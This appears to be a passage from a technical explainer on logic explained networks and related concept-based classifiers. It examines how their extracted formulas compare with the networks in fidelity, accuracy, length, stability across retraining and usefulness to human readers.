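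The right temperature depends on the task. Barbiero and colleagues used 5 for telling odd digits from even ones, where the concepts are the ten digits and all of them matter. They used 0.7 for bird species. In a test on data about political regimes, moderate changes in the temperature had only minor effects, but there training could adapt the weights to each setting, which can't happen when we change the temperature after training.

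Nothing so far makes the network prefer few concepts. That is the job of a penalty on the entropy of the shares, added to the usual loss L for each class:

H(α) = −Σ_j α_j ln α_j

total loss = L + λ Σ H(α), summed over the classes

The entropy is zero when a single concept has the whole share and largest when all the shares are equal. For the three concepts above it is about 0.92, out of a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. At a temperature of 1, the penalty changes with each γ at a rate of −α_j (ln α_j + H), or about −0.12, −0.01 and 0.13. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would therefore raise the first γ, leave the second almost unchanged and lower the third. An L1 penalty would lower all three at the same rate, regardless of their importance.

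Barbiero and colleagues compared the L1 and entropy penalties on a toy problem with four inputs. One class was the XOR of the first two inputs, so the other two were unnecessary. When the entropy layer was trained with an L1 penalty, the gate for the third input ended up at about 0.99. With the entropy penalty, the gates for the unnecessary inputs went close to zero, and the extracted formulas were correct. The data set had eight rows and the comparison shows only one trained network of each kind, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often the penalty succeeds on real data.

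A concept left out of the formula can still affect the network's answer. In the example, the third concept has a small gate and weak connections. At a score of 1, its total effect on the first hidden layer is at most 0.17 × 0.2, or about 0.03, compared with 2 for the first concept. Alone, it could change the answer only in a case that was already close. But the network for bird species receives 108 concepts, and a hundred concepts this weak could together contribute about 3.3, more than the strongest concept does. The entropy penalty discourages the network from using many weak concepts, though its weight λ was small in the published experiments, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. The engineers therefore can't assume that training has eliminated their combined effect, and have to compare the formula's answers with the network's.

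## Whether the formula describes the network

The engineers can check the formula by running it and the network on photographs from outside the training data. The formula's fidelity is the share of these photographs on which the two give the same answer. Papers on logic explained networks usually report fidelity with two other percentages. Model accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network gives the true label. Explanation accuracy measures how well the formula predicts the true labels when used alone as a classifier. A formula can identify waterbirds very accurately and still be poor at predicting the network's answers.

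### Ten photographs

The reserve's classifier follows "webbed OR (longlegs AND NOT hooked)". Suppose the extraction procedure has lost a term, as in the earlier example, and produced

(webbed AND NOT hooked) OR (longlegs AND NOT hooked).

The engineers try both on ten photographs. In two of them, the concept encoder has misclassified the muddy feet of a bird of prey as webbed.

| Photographs | Concepts scored as present | Truly a waterbird | Network | Formula |
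|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, goose | Webbed feet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heron | Long legs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avocet | Webbed feet, long legs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cormorant | Webbed feet, hooked bill | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparrow, pigeon | None | No | No | No |
| Secretary bird | Long legs, hooked bill | No | No | No |
| Falcon, eagle | Webbed feet, hooked bill | No | Yes | No |

The network is right about eight of the ten photographs and the formula about nine, so model accuracy is 80% and explanation accuracy is 90%. They agree on only seven, so fidelity is 70%. A warden who wants to sort birds by hand would do better with the formula than with the network, but using the formula to predict what the network will do with a new photograph will give the wrong answer three times in ten.

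The greedy version of the extraction would choose this formula, because the omitted term gets the cormorant right but the falcon and the eagle wrong. Omitting the term raises explanation accuracy in this example but lowers fidelity.

With yes-or-no answers, the formula and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, and these add up to at least 1, the fidelity must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. In the example, the limits are 70% and 90%, and the fidelity is at the lower limit because the two share no mistakes. Two classifiers that are both 80% accurate could agree on 60% to 100% of inputs. Fidelity therefore has to be measured, since it can't be calculated from the accuracies.

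### The benchmarks of 2021

Most of the published measurements date from 2021. Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy network on four tasks:

- MIMIC-II is a set of hospital records from 32,536 intensive-care patients. The task is to predict from 90 yes-or-no features whether a patient will recover or die.
- V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) describes 202 countries between 1789 and 2020. One network turns 483 detailed indicators, such as media bias, into 82 broader ones, such as freedom of expression. A second network uses the broader ones to decide whether a country is an electoral democracy, and the formulas describe only this second network.
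- MNIST even/odd uses the handwritten digits from earlier. The concepts are the ten digits and the classes are "even" and "odd".
- CUB is the bird dataset, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 108 concepts.

They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains a model on each set of four, tests it on the remaining part, and averages the results. For comparison, they trained ordinary neural networks, decision trees and Bayesian rule lists. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules, built by an algorithm that collects frequent patterns in the data and then uses Bayesian statistics to choose among them.

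| Task | Model accuracy: entropy network | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Explanation accuracy: entropy network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.1 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 49.5 |
| V-Dem | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 67.1 |
| MNIST even/odd | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 65.6 |
| CUB | 93.0 | 93.1 | 81.6 | 95.2 | 89.4 | 96.0 | 76.1 |

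The entropy network classifies about as well as an ordinary one, so the additional layer reduces accuracy little, if at all. It is much more accurate than the decision tree on two of the tasks, though the comparison slightly favours it because Barbiero and colleagues limited the height of the trees to keep their rules short. They also ran the rule lists with default settings because tuning would have taken too long. On CUB, training a rule list and extracting its rules took about 73 hours, compared with three minutes for the entropy network.

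The difference between model accuracy and explanation accuracy doesn't show how much the formula loses, because the two columns use different measures. Explanation accuracy here is an average of F1 scores, one per class. An F1 score is 2h/(2h + m + a), where h is the number of correct "yes" answers, m the number of misses and a the number of false alarms, so correct "no" answers don't count. For example, a decision tree's rules are the tree itself, so the two can't disagree, yet the tree's explanation accuracy is 8 points lower than its model accuracy on MIMIC-II and 8 points higher on CUB.

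On V-Dem the two measures agree closely for the tree (85.6 and 85.5) and for the rule list (91.2 both times), so the drop from 94.5 for the entropy network to 89.9 for its formula is probably a real loss of accuracy. The formula is slightly less accurate than the rule list there, and it is also less accurate on the other three tasks, by 0.2 to 4 points. People who apply the formula by hand don't get the network's advantage in accuracy, but they do get a much shorter set of rules.

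### How often the two agree

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) compared the fidelity of all four designs. These are the results for the hospital records and the birds:

| Task | μ network | ReLU network | ψ network | Entropy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 88.4% | 75.6% | 51.6% | 79.1% |
| CUB | 95.2% | 89.3% | 77.3% | 99.9% |

On the hospital records, the entropy network's formula disagrees with the network for about one patient in five. For the ψ network, fidelity, the share of cases where formula and network agree, is only 51.6%. A coin toss would match any yes-or-no classifier half the time, so the formula contains almost no information about the network's answers. This is disappointing because the ψ network is the only design that gives every hidden neuron its own formula. On V-Dem and the digits, fidelity is 90.9% and 99.6% for the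 entropy network and 69.7% and 65.7% for the ψ network.

Barbiero and colleagues report that the entropy network's fidelity exceeds 90% on every dataset except MIMIC-II, and conclude that it is "very close to a white box model". They also recommend the method for deploying such models safely. But MIMIC-II is the medical task, where a doctor would have the strongest reason to care whether the formula matches the network.

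Even a high fidelity needs to be compared with what a trivial formula would achieve. If a network predicts recovery for 75% of patients, the formula "every patient recovers" has a fidelity of 75%, although it uses no information about the patient. With 200 bird species, each species accounts for about one photograph in 200. If we check the formula for one species on its own, a formula that always output "no" would therefore match an accurate network about 99.5% of the time, and a fidelity of 99.9% would be only a small improvement. The explanation accuracy helps here because a formula that always outputs "no" has no correct "yes" answers and gets a low F1 score. The average explanation accuracy of 95.2% shows that the formulas for most species do identify them.

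The 2021 preprint also makes the stronger claim that the explanations "will perfectly match" the classifier's predictions. Its own results contradict this, since none of the eight figures in the table above is 100%. Later texts are more careful. The abstract of the journal version, *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023), claims better classification than decision trees and "more compact and meaningful explanations", but not a perfect match. In their overview chapter of the same year, Ciravegna and colleagues write that pruning is used so that explanations "can be a faithful representation" of the model. AIhub's *tell explaining neural networks using logic* (2025), an article on a rival method, explains that logic explained networks derive their formulas after training, so the formulas may not fit the model's behaviour exactly.

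Barbiero and colleagues rejected the label "post-hoc" for their approach because it builds constraints into the network and its training. The training does prepare the network to be described by a short formula, but the label is also accurate because the network never uses that formula.

### Where the disagreements come from

The formula and the network would always agree if the network received only the rounded scores of the concepts in the formula, every combination of those concepts occurred in the data, and the formula kept a term for every combination with the answer "yes". Each of these assumptions can fail.

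Because of rounding, photographs in the same row of the truth table can get different answers from the network. For example, a network might output "yes" when the scores for webbed feet and long legs add up to more than 1.5. It would output "yes" for a clear photograph of an avocet with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, but not for a blurred one with scores of 0.6 and 0.7.

The extraction procedure can make this loss larger than necessary. Suppose 100 photographs share a row and the network answers "yes" for 40 of them. The best possible formula answers "no" for the whole row and matches the network on 60. But each "yes" counts in favour of the row's term, and if the term is frequent enough to stay in the formula, the formula matches only 40. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this happens, for instance "long legs" into "fairly long legs" and "very long legs". This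 reduces collisions, but the wardens then have more concepts to learn and the truth table has more rows to fill.

However, rounding probably has little to do with the poor results on MIMIC-II, because the features are already 0 or 1 before the network receives them. The entropy network got its best result on the bird photographs, where the encoder produces scores between 0 and 1.

A more likely cause on the MIMIC-II hospital records is the combined influence of weak concepts that the entropy network still uses but the formula omits. The formulas had 3.5 terms on average, while the network received 90 features. Two patients can therefore match on every term in the formula and still differ in dozens of features that can affect the network's output. The μ network doesn't have this problem because pruning removes all connections from an omitted concept, and its fidelity on MIMIC-II was 9 points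 higher. This supports the explanation only weakly, since the two networks differ in other ways and the entropy network had the higher fidelity on CUB.

If the inputs are already 0 or 1 and the omitted concepts have no connections, the μ network's remaining 12% of disagreements should come from terms that the formula lacks. These terms could add up even if each covers only one patient. Suppose a network predicts recovery for 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are covered by three common combinations of features and the other 200 each have a unique combination. A combination that occurs once in the training data will usually not occur in the validation set, so the greedy search rejects all 200 terms one at a time, and the formula is wrong about a fifth of the predicted recoveries.

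For the ψ network, the accumulated rounding at its hidden neurons comes on top of all this.

Some of the gap looks avoidable. The greedy search could select for fidelity by comparing candidate formulas with the network's answers instead of the true labels. Barbiero and colleagues also chose the strength of the entropy penalty and the temperature for high model accuracy and high explanation accuracy, rather than for fidelity. Selecting for fidelity would produce longer formulas. It would also reproduce the network's mistakes, which would be useful to an examiner looking for them.

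### What "for all" covers

The formula for a class starts with ∀ ("for all"), and in Barbiero and colleagues' derivation it applies to every possible combination of the selected concepts. The 2021 preprint assumes that the rules also hold for combinations that never occurred in the data. Even if each of the 11,788 bird photographs had a different combination of concepts, they would cover only one in 3 × 10²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁸ possible combinations.

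They probably cover far fewer. The labels for the birds' features were noisy, so Barbiero and colleagues cleaned them species by species, counting a feature as present only if at least half of the photographs of that species had it. If this gives every photograph of a species the same labels, as it appears to, the dataset contains at most 200 different label profiles. The encoder's scores vary more than that, but training pushes them towards those profiles. The formula for a species then only has to separate one profile from 199 others, which may explain how formulas with about four terms reach a fidelity of 99.9%. It also makes that figure weak evidence of how well the formulas match the network on a bird with an unusual mixture of features, such as a hybrid or a juvenile.

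If only four concepts are selected, they have 16 combinations, and thousands of photographs may well include all of them. But the network also receives the other 104 concepts, and each of those 16 combinations can occur with any of 2¹⁰⁴ combinations of the others, about 2 × 10³¹. A complete truth table over the four concepts proves that the formula holds for all inputs only if the other 104 can never change the network's answer.

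The digits are small enough to show what goes wrong when combinations are missing. Barbiero and colleagues give the correct rule for odd digits as

odd ↔ one XOR three XOR five XOR seven XOR nine,

and they report that the entropy network was the only method to find it. A plain OR of the same five digits fits the data equally well. So does a list of five ANDs, each with one odd digit present and the other nine digits absent. The reported length of the extracted formula, 50, suggests that it was this last one. All three rules agree whenever exactly one digit is present, which is what happens with clearly written digits.

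The three formulas differ on a smudged digit for which the encoder scores both 3 and 5 above 0.5. The OR classifies it as odd, and the other two do not. If the score for 9 is also above 0.5, the XOR classifies it as odd too, because a chain of XORs is true whenever an odd number of its parts are true. Clear digits can't show which rule the network follows. The engineers could find out by feeding all 1,024 combinations of zeros and ones directly to the task predictor, which would test "for all" much better than more photographs of digits.

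Barbiero and colleagues used cross-validation, so their test examples came from the same collections as their training examples. They nevertheless title their table of results "out-of-distribution fidelity", a phrase that normally refers to data of a different kind from the training data. The percentages in the table are good estimates for more hospital records of the same kind, but we can't apply them to another hospital without a new test.

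A formula also describes only the network it came from. Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas from the five rounds of cross-validation. This consistency was 100% for the digits but 35.5% for the birds and 28.8% for the hospital records. Networks trained on largely the same photographs can therefore produce high-fidelity formulas that mention mostly different features. Many bird features occur together, so several short formulas can pick out the same species. After retraining the network, the engineers have to extract and test the formula again.

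### Letting the rule make the prediction

All these problems arise because the network produces the answer and the formula is a separate object. Some researchers therefore want the explanation itself to produce the answer. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call this "explanatory alignment", meaning that an explanation should directly underlie the prediction and not rationalise it afterwards.

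One way to get there is to restrict the network until we can translate it exactly. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent explainable logic layers*, cite the lack of fidelity in earlier methods as a reason for their design, TELL, which allows only positive weights in a layer and combines them with particular activation functions. A simple case shows why positive weights help. Take a unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 that outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches 5. Turning an input on can never change a "yes" into a "no", so we only need to list the smallest combinations that are sufficient:

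(c1 AND c2) OR (c1 AND c3)

The formula matches the network exactly for inputs of 0 and 1, including combinations that no photograph contains, but not for scores in between. For example, when all three scores are 0.6, the formula gives "yes" after rounding, but the network's sum is only 4.2, which is too low for a "yes".

The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and others published in 2023, builds a new rule for every input. Small neural networks select the concepts that matter for that input and which of them to negate. The model then computes the class score by applying the rule to the concept scores with fuzzy logic. For the heron, with scores of 0.97 for long legs and 0.03 for a hooked bill, the rule might be "longlegs AND NOT hooked". If AND is the minimum, the class score is 0.97. The rule describes this last step exactly, because the model uses the rule itself to compute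 the class score.

The reason the model constructed that rule remains hidden. Each concept can appear plainly, appear with NOT or be absent, so three concepts allow 27 rules and 108 concepts allow about 3 × 10⁵¹. For a bird with webbed feet, the networks that construct the rule can produce the answer "yes" with the rule "webbed" or "no" with the rule "NOT webbed". These networks work from long lists of unnamed numbers. A global description would have to collect the rules from many photographs, and it would again cover only those photographs.

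Concept-based memory reasoning, from 2024, reduces this freedom by learning a fixed list of rules for each class. For every input, a neural network called the selector chooses a rule from the list, and the model applies it to the concept scores. The reserve's list for "waterbird" might contain these two:

- webbed AND NOT hooked
- longlegs AND NOT hooked

Anyone who reads the list can be certain that the model will never classify a bird with a hooked-bill score of 1 as a waterbird, because both rules would be false and the selector's choice between them would not matter. This guarantee holds for every combination of concepts, and the engineers can check it before anyone uses the model.

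The list doesn't determine which rule applies to the next photograph, however. For a heron, the second rule gives "yes" and the first gives "no", so the answer depends on the selector, an ordinary neural network with access to more than the concept scores. In the worst case, the list contains "webbed" and "NOT webbed". For any bird, one of these is true, so the selector can produce any answer for any photograph, and the rules explain nothing even though they are applied exactly. How much the model reveals therefore depends on how often the rules disagree, which an observer can measure by applying all of them to the same photographs.

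### Logic gates inside the network

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, put logical operations between the concepts and the classes instead of using a separate selector. They start from a concept bottleneck model, which calculates each class score as a weighted sum of concept scores. A weighted sum can't represent relations such as "white fur or brown fur, but not both", which they use to describe the arctic fox.

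Their additional layer consists of logic neurons, each of which receives two concepts. A neuron calculates 16 fuzzy operations on the pair, including AND, OR, XOR and implication, using the product formulas from semantic-based regularisation. Training gives each operation i a share gᵢ, and the shares of one neuron add up to 1. The neuron's output is the largest weighted result:

z = maxᵢ gᵢ · opᵢ(a, b)

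The class score is then a weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs. Training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Choosing the pairs of concepts at random worked as well as learning them, so the published models use random pairs.

The table gives accuracy on CUB, AwA2 (a set of 50 animal species) and CIFAR-100. The middle row shows a bottleneck model with an ordinary hidden layer instead of the logic.

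| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of concepts | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Hidden layer | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logic neurons | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |

The logic neurons are more accurate on all three, and they use fewer weights than the plain sum. These percentages are not comparable with the entropy network's 93.0% on CUB, because the concept labels, the encoders and the training and test splits all differ. In their one direct comparison with logic explained networks, Vemuri and colleagues trained their model and a ψ network on the true concept labels of CUB, without an encoder. Their model reached 64% and the ψ network 51%. The ψ network is the weakest of the older designs, so a comparison with the entropy network would have been more informative.

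They also tested the model on generated images of simple shapes whose classes followed known rules, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both". The logic neurons recovered the correct formula in every case they report and made no classification errors, while the Deep Concept Reasoner misclassified between 0.4% and 1.7% of the images. The Deep Concept Reasoner also needed longer rules, because it has only AND, OR and NOT and must build XOR from them. This is good evidence that the method can find a logical rule when one exists, though the test used only a few concepts and two training runs per model.

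In that experiment each class was the output of a single logic neuron, so the formula was the whole calculation. A model for the CUB photographs, by contrast, has 250 logic neurons, and each species' score is a weighted sum of all 250, which makes 50,000 weights for the 200 species. Vemuri and colleagues call such a sum a "logic formula", but it has no truth value and can't be simplified by the laws of logic. They show readers the parts with the largest weights and don't measure the fidelity of those parts, meaning how often they alone would give the same answer as the full sum.

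The name of a logic neuron can also be misleading. Suppose training gives XOR a share of 0.7 and OR a share of 0.2. If a photograph has concept scores of 0.9 and 0.2, XOR comes to 0.74 and OR to 0.92. Multiplied by their shares, these become about 0.52 and 0.18, so the neuron's output comes from XOR. For another photograph with scores of 0.9 and 0.9, the products are about 0.13 and 0.20, so the output comes from OR. This can't happen if one share is close to 1, so a reader needs to know the shares before trusting the label "XOR".

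Stacking logic layers would allow rules about more than two concepts, but accuracy on CUB fell from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three. Each predicate for real photographs therefore still relates only two concepts. One example for the ringed kingfisher is that a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts. This implication is also true of every bird without spotted wings, so a high output from its neuron may mean only that the bird doesn't have spotted wings. The reader has to check the concept scores and the weights to find out what the neuron contributes to the answer "ringed kingfisher".

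## Who can read the formula, and what they can do with it

Engineers can measure fidelity without showing the formula to anyone. Whether the formula helps a person depends partly on its length and partly on who is reading it. Researchers have often measured the length of formulas but have hardly studied the people who read them.

### How long the formulas are

Ciravegna and colleagues and Barbiero and colleagues use length as a stand-in for difficulty. They put each formula into disjunctive normal form and count the concepts in it, including repetitions. These are their averages:

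| Task | Entropy network | μ network | ReLU network | ψ network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 3.5 | 15.8 | 39.5 | 20.6 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| V-Dem | 3.1 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 145.7 |
| MNIST even/odd | 50.0 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 96.9 | 47.5 | 1,352.3 |
| CUB | 3.7 | 14.7 | 60.6 | 16.0 | 45.9 | 8.9 |

The entropy network has the shortest formulas on every task except the digits. The largest gap in length is on the digits, between the rule lists and all the other methods.

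These figures exaggerate how hard trees and rule lists are to use, because nobody has to read them in disjunctive normal form. Suppose the wardens had this rule list: if the bird has webbed feet, answer "yes"; otherwise, if it has a hooked bill, answer "no"; otherwise, if it has long legs, answer "yes"; otherwise, answer "no". The direct translation is

webbed OR (NOT webbed AND NOT hooked AND longlegs).

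When a list is written as a formula, each later line has to repeat the negations of the earlier ones, so a long list can become a very long formula. Someone reading the list itself stops at the first line that fits. Similarly, the trees for MIMIC-II had at most five levels, so a doctor could classify any patient by answering at most five questions. The figure of 66.6 comes from adding up the conditions on many paths.

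The formulas that the papers print are also shorter than the typical ones. Ciravegna and colleagues show a selection of the best rules, including this one from a μ network:

even ↔ NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine

It contains five concepts, while the average for μ networks on the same task is 80.5.

### The limit of nine concepts

Barbiero and colleagues say laypeople can handle at most about nine concepts, citing three works on working memory, the system that holds a few things in mind for a short time. In 1956, George Miller reported that people can repeat back seven items, plus or minus two. In 2001, Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Ma, Husain and Bays (2014) discuss the view that there is no fixed limit, because people divide a limited resource among all the items and remember each one less precisely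 as the number grows.

Nine is therefore the top of Miller's range, and the other two works don't support it as a limit. Under Cowan's limit of four, the entropy network's formulas would still pass on three of the four tasks, but the rule lists for the birds, which have 8.9 concepts, would fail.

This research is relevant to a warden who memorises a rule and applies it in the field, but has little relevance to one who can check the conditions one at a time on a card. Miller also found that the limit applies to chunks, groups that a person has learned to treat as one item, so the number of chunks in a formula depends on the reader. An ornithologist may remember "hooked bill AND talons AND forward-facing eyes" as "bird of prey", while a beginner has to remember three separate features.

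A simple count of concepts can be misleading. The entropy network's formula for odd digits has 50 concepts, far above the line, but its five ANDs all follow the same pattern, so a reader can summarise it as "exactly one odd digit and nothing else". The formula for a single bird species has fewer than four concepts on average, but there are 200 species, so a reader who wants to understand the whole classifier has to read about 750 concepts.

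Ciravegna and colleagues cite the same three works when they suggest giving each neuron of a ψ network between two and nine inputs. But a reader of the final formula has to understand all the neurons together. In the digit experiments, each neuron had at most four inputs, and the formulas still averaged 97 concepts.

### A rule about democracy

One of the μ network's rules for V-Dem, the data on political regimes, has only five concepts, well below the proposed limit, and contains no NOT or OR:

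Elect_Dem ↔ v2x_freexp_altinf AND v2x_frassoc_thick AND v2xel_frefair AND v2x_elecoff AND v2xcl_rol

A reader who doesn't know the codes could still apply this rule to a spreadsheet, but would not know what it says about any country. V-Dem's codebook supplies the meanings:

| Code | What the index measures |
|---|---|
| v2x_freexp_altinf | Freedom of expression and alternative sources of information |
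| v2x_frassoc_thick | Freedom of association |
| v2xel_frefair | Clean elections |
| v2x_elecoff | Whether the people in office were elected |
| v2xcl_rol | Equality before the law and individual liberty |

A reader with the codebook can read the rule as "a country is an electoral democracy if and only if it scores above 0.5 on all five indices." The codebook removes the formula's semantic opacity for that reader without changing the formula or the network.

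A political scientist would also notice that V-Dem calculates its electoral democracy index from five other indices: the first four in the table and one for the right to vote. The labels in this experiment came from V-Dem's high-level indices, so the network's rule largely reproduces how V-Dem's researchers constructed the label. This is a good sign for the method, since the rule includes the right components, but the rule is not a discovery about what makes countries democratic.

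The entropy network produced a separate formula for each of the two classes:

- electoral democracy ↔ clean elections AND elected officials AND civil society participation
- not an electoral democracy ↔ NOT clean elections OR NOT elected officials OR NOT civil society participation OR NOT equal access to power OR NOT equal distribution of resources

These formulas contradict each other. A country with clean elections, elected officials and an active civil society, but a very unequal distribution of resources, satisfies both. The network gives only one answer for such a country, and we can't tell which from the formulas. A reader who saw only one formula would not notice the problem.

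The bird rules use much easier vocabulary, but an ornithologist may learn just as little from them. The entropy network's formula classifies a bird as a black-billed cuckoo if and only if it has grey legs and a brown crown, and doesn't mention the bill. The rule works because the classifier only has to separate this cuckoo from 199 other species, and it would be little use in a field guide.

### When retraining changes the rule

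Retraining often changes the concepts in the entropy network's formulas, as its consistency scores in the last section showed. Barbiero and colleagues and Ciravegna and colleagues also measured the other methods, again over five training runs:

| Task | Entropy network | μ network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 28.8% | 71.4% | 40.5% | 30.5% |
| V-Dem | 46.3% | 41.7% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
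| MNIST even/odd | 100% | 100% | 41.7% | 100% |
| CUB | 35.5% | 76.9% | 21.5% | 42.9% |

If the score is the average share of the five formulas in which a concept appears, as the description suggests, its lowest possible value is 20%, because every concept counted appears in at least one formula. A score of 28.8% then means a typical concept appears in only one or two of the five. The entropy network's perfect score on the digits is less impressive because its formulas there mention all ten digits. The measure also ignores how a formula combines its concepts, so "A AND B" and "A OR NOT B" would count as fully consistent.

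Suppose the reserve trains five equally accurate networks and gets a different rule for herons from each. One rule uses long legs and a grey back, another a long neck and a yellow bill. An ornithologist can't conclude from the first rule that leg length is what distinguishes herons in these photographs, because an equally accurate network gave a rule without it. An engineer also learns less about the training method, since a concept may be in the formula because the method tends to select it or because of the random starting weights. Each formula may still describe its own network well, which is enough for an examiner who has to check one model.

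Short formulas probably make this worse, because a network that has to pick three or four of many overlapping features can choose them in many ways. The μ network's longer formulas were much more consistent on MIMIC-II and CUB, though not on V-Dem. A reader who wants to learn about the data could train several networks and trust mainly the concepts that recur across their formulas. In the published V-Dem examples, clean elections and elected officials appear in the rules for electoral democracy from three of the four network designs.

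### Predicting, correcting and contesting an answer

To predict the classifier's next answer, a warden needs the concept scores as well as the formula. If she judges the bird's features herself, her prediction can be wrong when her judgements differ from the concept encoder's scores. If the two match on each feature 95% of the time, independently, they will match on all four features of a short rule about 81% of the time, and on all ten features of a longer one about 60% of the time. Not every mismatch changes the answer, but this is a better argument for short formulas than the limits of working memory, because it applies even when she has the rule in front of her.

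The formula is more directly useful for corrections. When the encoder mistakes a falcon's muddy feet for webbed ones, the warden can set that score to zero and run the task predictor again. From the reserve's formula, "webbed OR (longlegs AND NOT hooked)", she can predict that this will change the answer to "no". She can also predict that correcting a duck's score for "hooked bill" would make no difference. If a network has 108 concepts, a rule that uses four of them helps her choose which to check first. She should still rerun the network, because concepts outside the formula may affect its answer.

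People who want to contest a decision can use a formula in a similar way. Imagine that a bank's formula for refusing a loan is

arrears OR (lowincome AND NOT guarantor).

An applicant with a low income, no guarantor and no arrears can see from the formula that finding a guarantor should be enough for approval. If she also had arrears, a guarantor wouldn't be enough, because the first part of the formula would still be true. She can also object to the rule itself, or point out that the bank has her income wrong. But if the formula matches the network on only 79% of cases, as the entropy network's did on MIMIC-II, she might meet its conditions for approval and still be refused. She would need the bank to run the network on her corrected record, and could use the formula only to choose which corrections to try.

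### Finding a bias

Ciravegna and colleagues give "snow AND tree ↔ wolf" as a hypothetical example of a formula that would reveal a bias in the training photographs. Anyone who reads the rule can tell that the classifier relies on the background, even without knowing anything about wolves or neural networks. The rule about lipstick and necklaces from the celebrity portraits is a similar example that came from a trained network.

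A formula can reveal such a shortcut only if the engineers put the relevant concept on their list. If the list had contained only ears, fur and tails, snow could not have appeared in any formula. The reader also has to recognise that something is wrong, which is harder in technical fields.

Malware detection, where software tells harmful programs from harmless ones, is one such field. In *Rule Extraction and Interaction-Aware Explainability*, Anthony, Galadima and colleagues (2025) extracted global rules from a black-box detector that was not a logic explained network. The rules showed that the detector often relied more on oddities in a file's structure than on the behaviour that experts associate with known attacks. That should worry an analyst, since an attacker may be able to remove those oddities without changing what the program does. A layperson reading the same rules would probably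 have noticed nothing unusual.

### Rules at work

Formulas can also be useful when no person reads them. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify it. Ciravegna and colleagues trained a network to recognise the species and features of the birds in CUB, then used rules from logic explained networks to reject suspicious photographs. If an attack changes the answer from "sparrow" to "cormorant" but leaves the feature scores as they were, the outputs break the rule for cormorants.

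The rules considerably improved the network's accuracy under a strong attack. The rules from the ReLU network worked best because they were more detailed, though that detail also makes them long and tiresome for people to read. However, the attack targeted the species, and an attacker who knew about the rules could try to alter the feature scores as well.

The most substantial recent application is again in malware detection. Homola, Anthony and colleagues, in *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, describe their experience with several methods on EMBER, a collection of data about Windows program files. In 2025 they reported these results for three of the methods:

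| Method | Accuracy | False alarms among harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| Decision tree | 91.6% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary neural network | 91.3% | 7.0% |

Out of 1,000 harmless files, the logic explained network would wrongly flag about 65 and the tree about 91. That difference matters to an analyst who has to check each alarm, but the accuracies are close and the note is not presented as a rigorous comparison.

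The explanations were less successful. Homola and colleagues write that the global rules from these networks are often too complex, and they used a modified version to make the rules more compact. Malware experts accepted some of the rules for individual files but found many of the explanations from the various methods too simple to offer much insight. The same formula can be both too complex and too simple, because an OR of a hundred obvious conditions is long without being informative. Homola and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly due to the data, since EMBER describes files without running them. Data on what the programs do might lead to more interesting rules.

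Their example of a rule for an individual file also shows how easily a formula can mislead. In words, the rule is "the file has a section with high entropy AND the file has a signature". High entropy means that the contents look random, often because they are compressed or encrypted. The accompanying text describes the rule as a sign of packed or *unsigned* malware, so the printed formula seems to lack a NOT. Someone who read only the formula would think the experts had approved a rule that treats having a signature, rather than lacking one, as a sign of malware.

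### Tests with people

The 2021 papers on logic explained networks measured the length of the formulas but did not test whether people could use them. One established test is forward simulation, in which participants try to predict a model's answers. In *VisionLogic* (2025), for example, participants learned to predict an image classifier's answers from explanations based on visual concepts. They trained in sessions with 5, 10 and 15 images, shown with explanations and the classifier's decisions, and had to predict its answers for seven new images without explanations.

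*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the same kind of task to examine inaccurate explanations. Participants saw heatmaps that were meant to mark the parts of a time series on which a simulated AI had based its answer. The heatmaps overlapped with the truly relevant parts by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. A similar experiment with formulas could show how much a fidelity of 79% harms a reader.

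People may also misunderstand the concepts themselves. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tests this separately. In that study, 42 participants rated concepts found in texts and looked for the odd one out among four examples, while 24 others took part in forward simulation. Separate tests would be useful for the bird rules too, because a warden who fails to predict the classifier's output may have trouble with the logic or may not know what a supercilium is.

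*Rules or Weights?* (2026) is more relevant because it compares logical rules with numerical weights. In one part, participants thought aloud while using a decision tree to sort wines into two types. They followed a path from the top, checking the alcohol content against one threshold, then the next property against another. Some later recalled the wrong property or threshold, and one could not always remember the names. Participants who received weights sometimes avoided the multiplication and estimated the result from the picture. This part gives no performance scores because the experimenters had partly guided the participants. It supports a modest version of the argument from working memory, that people can follow a rule in front of them but make mistakes when they have to remember it.

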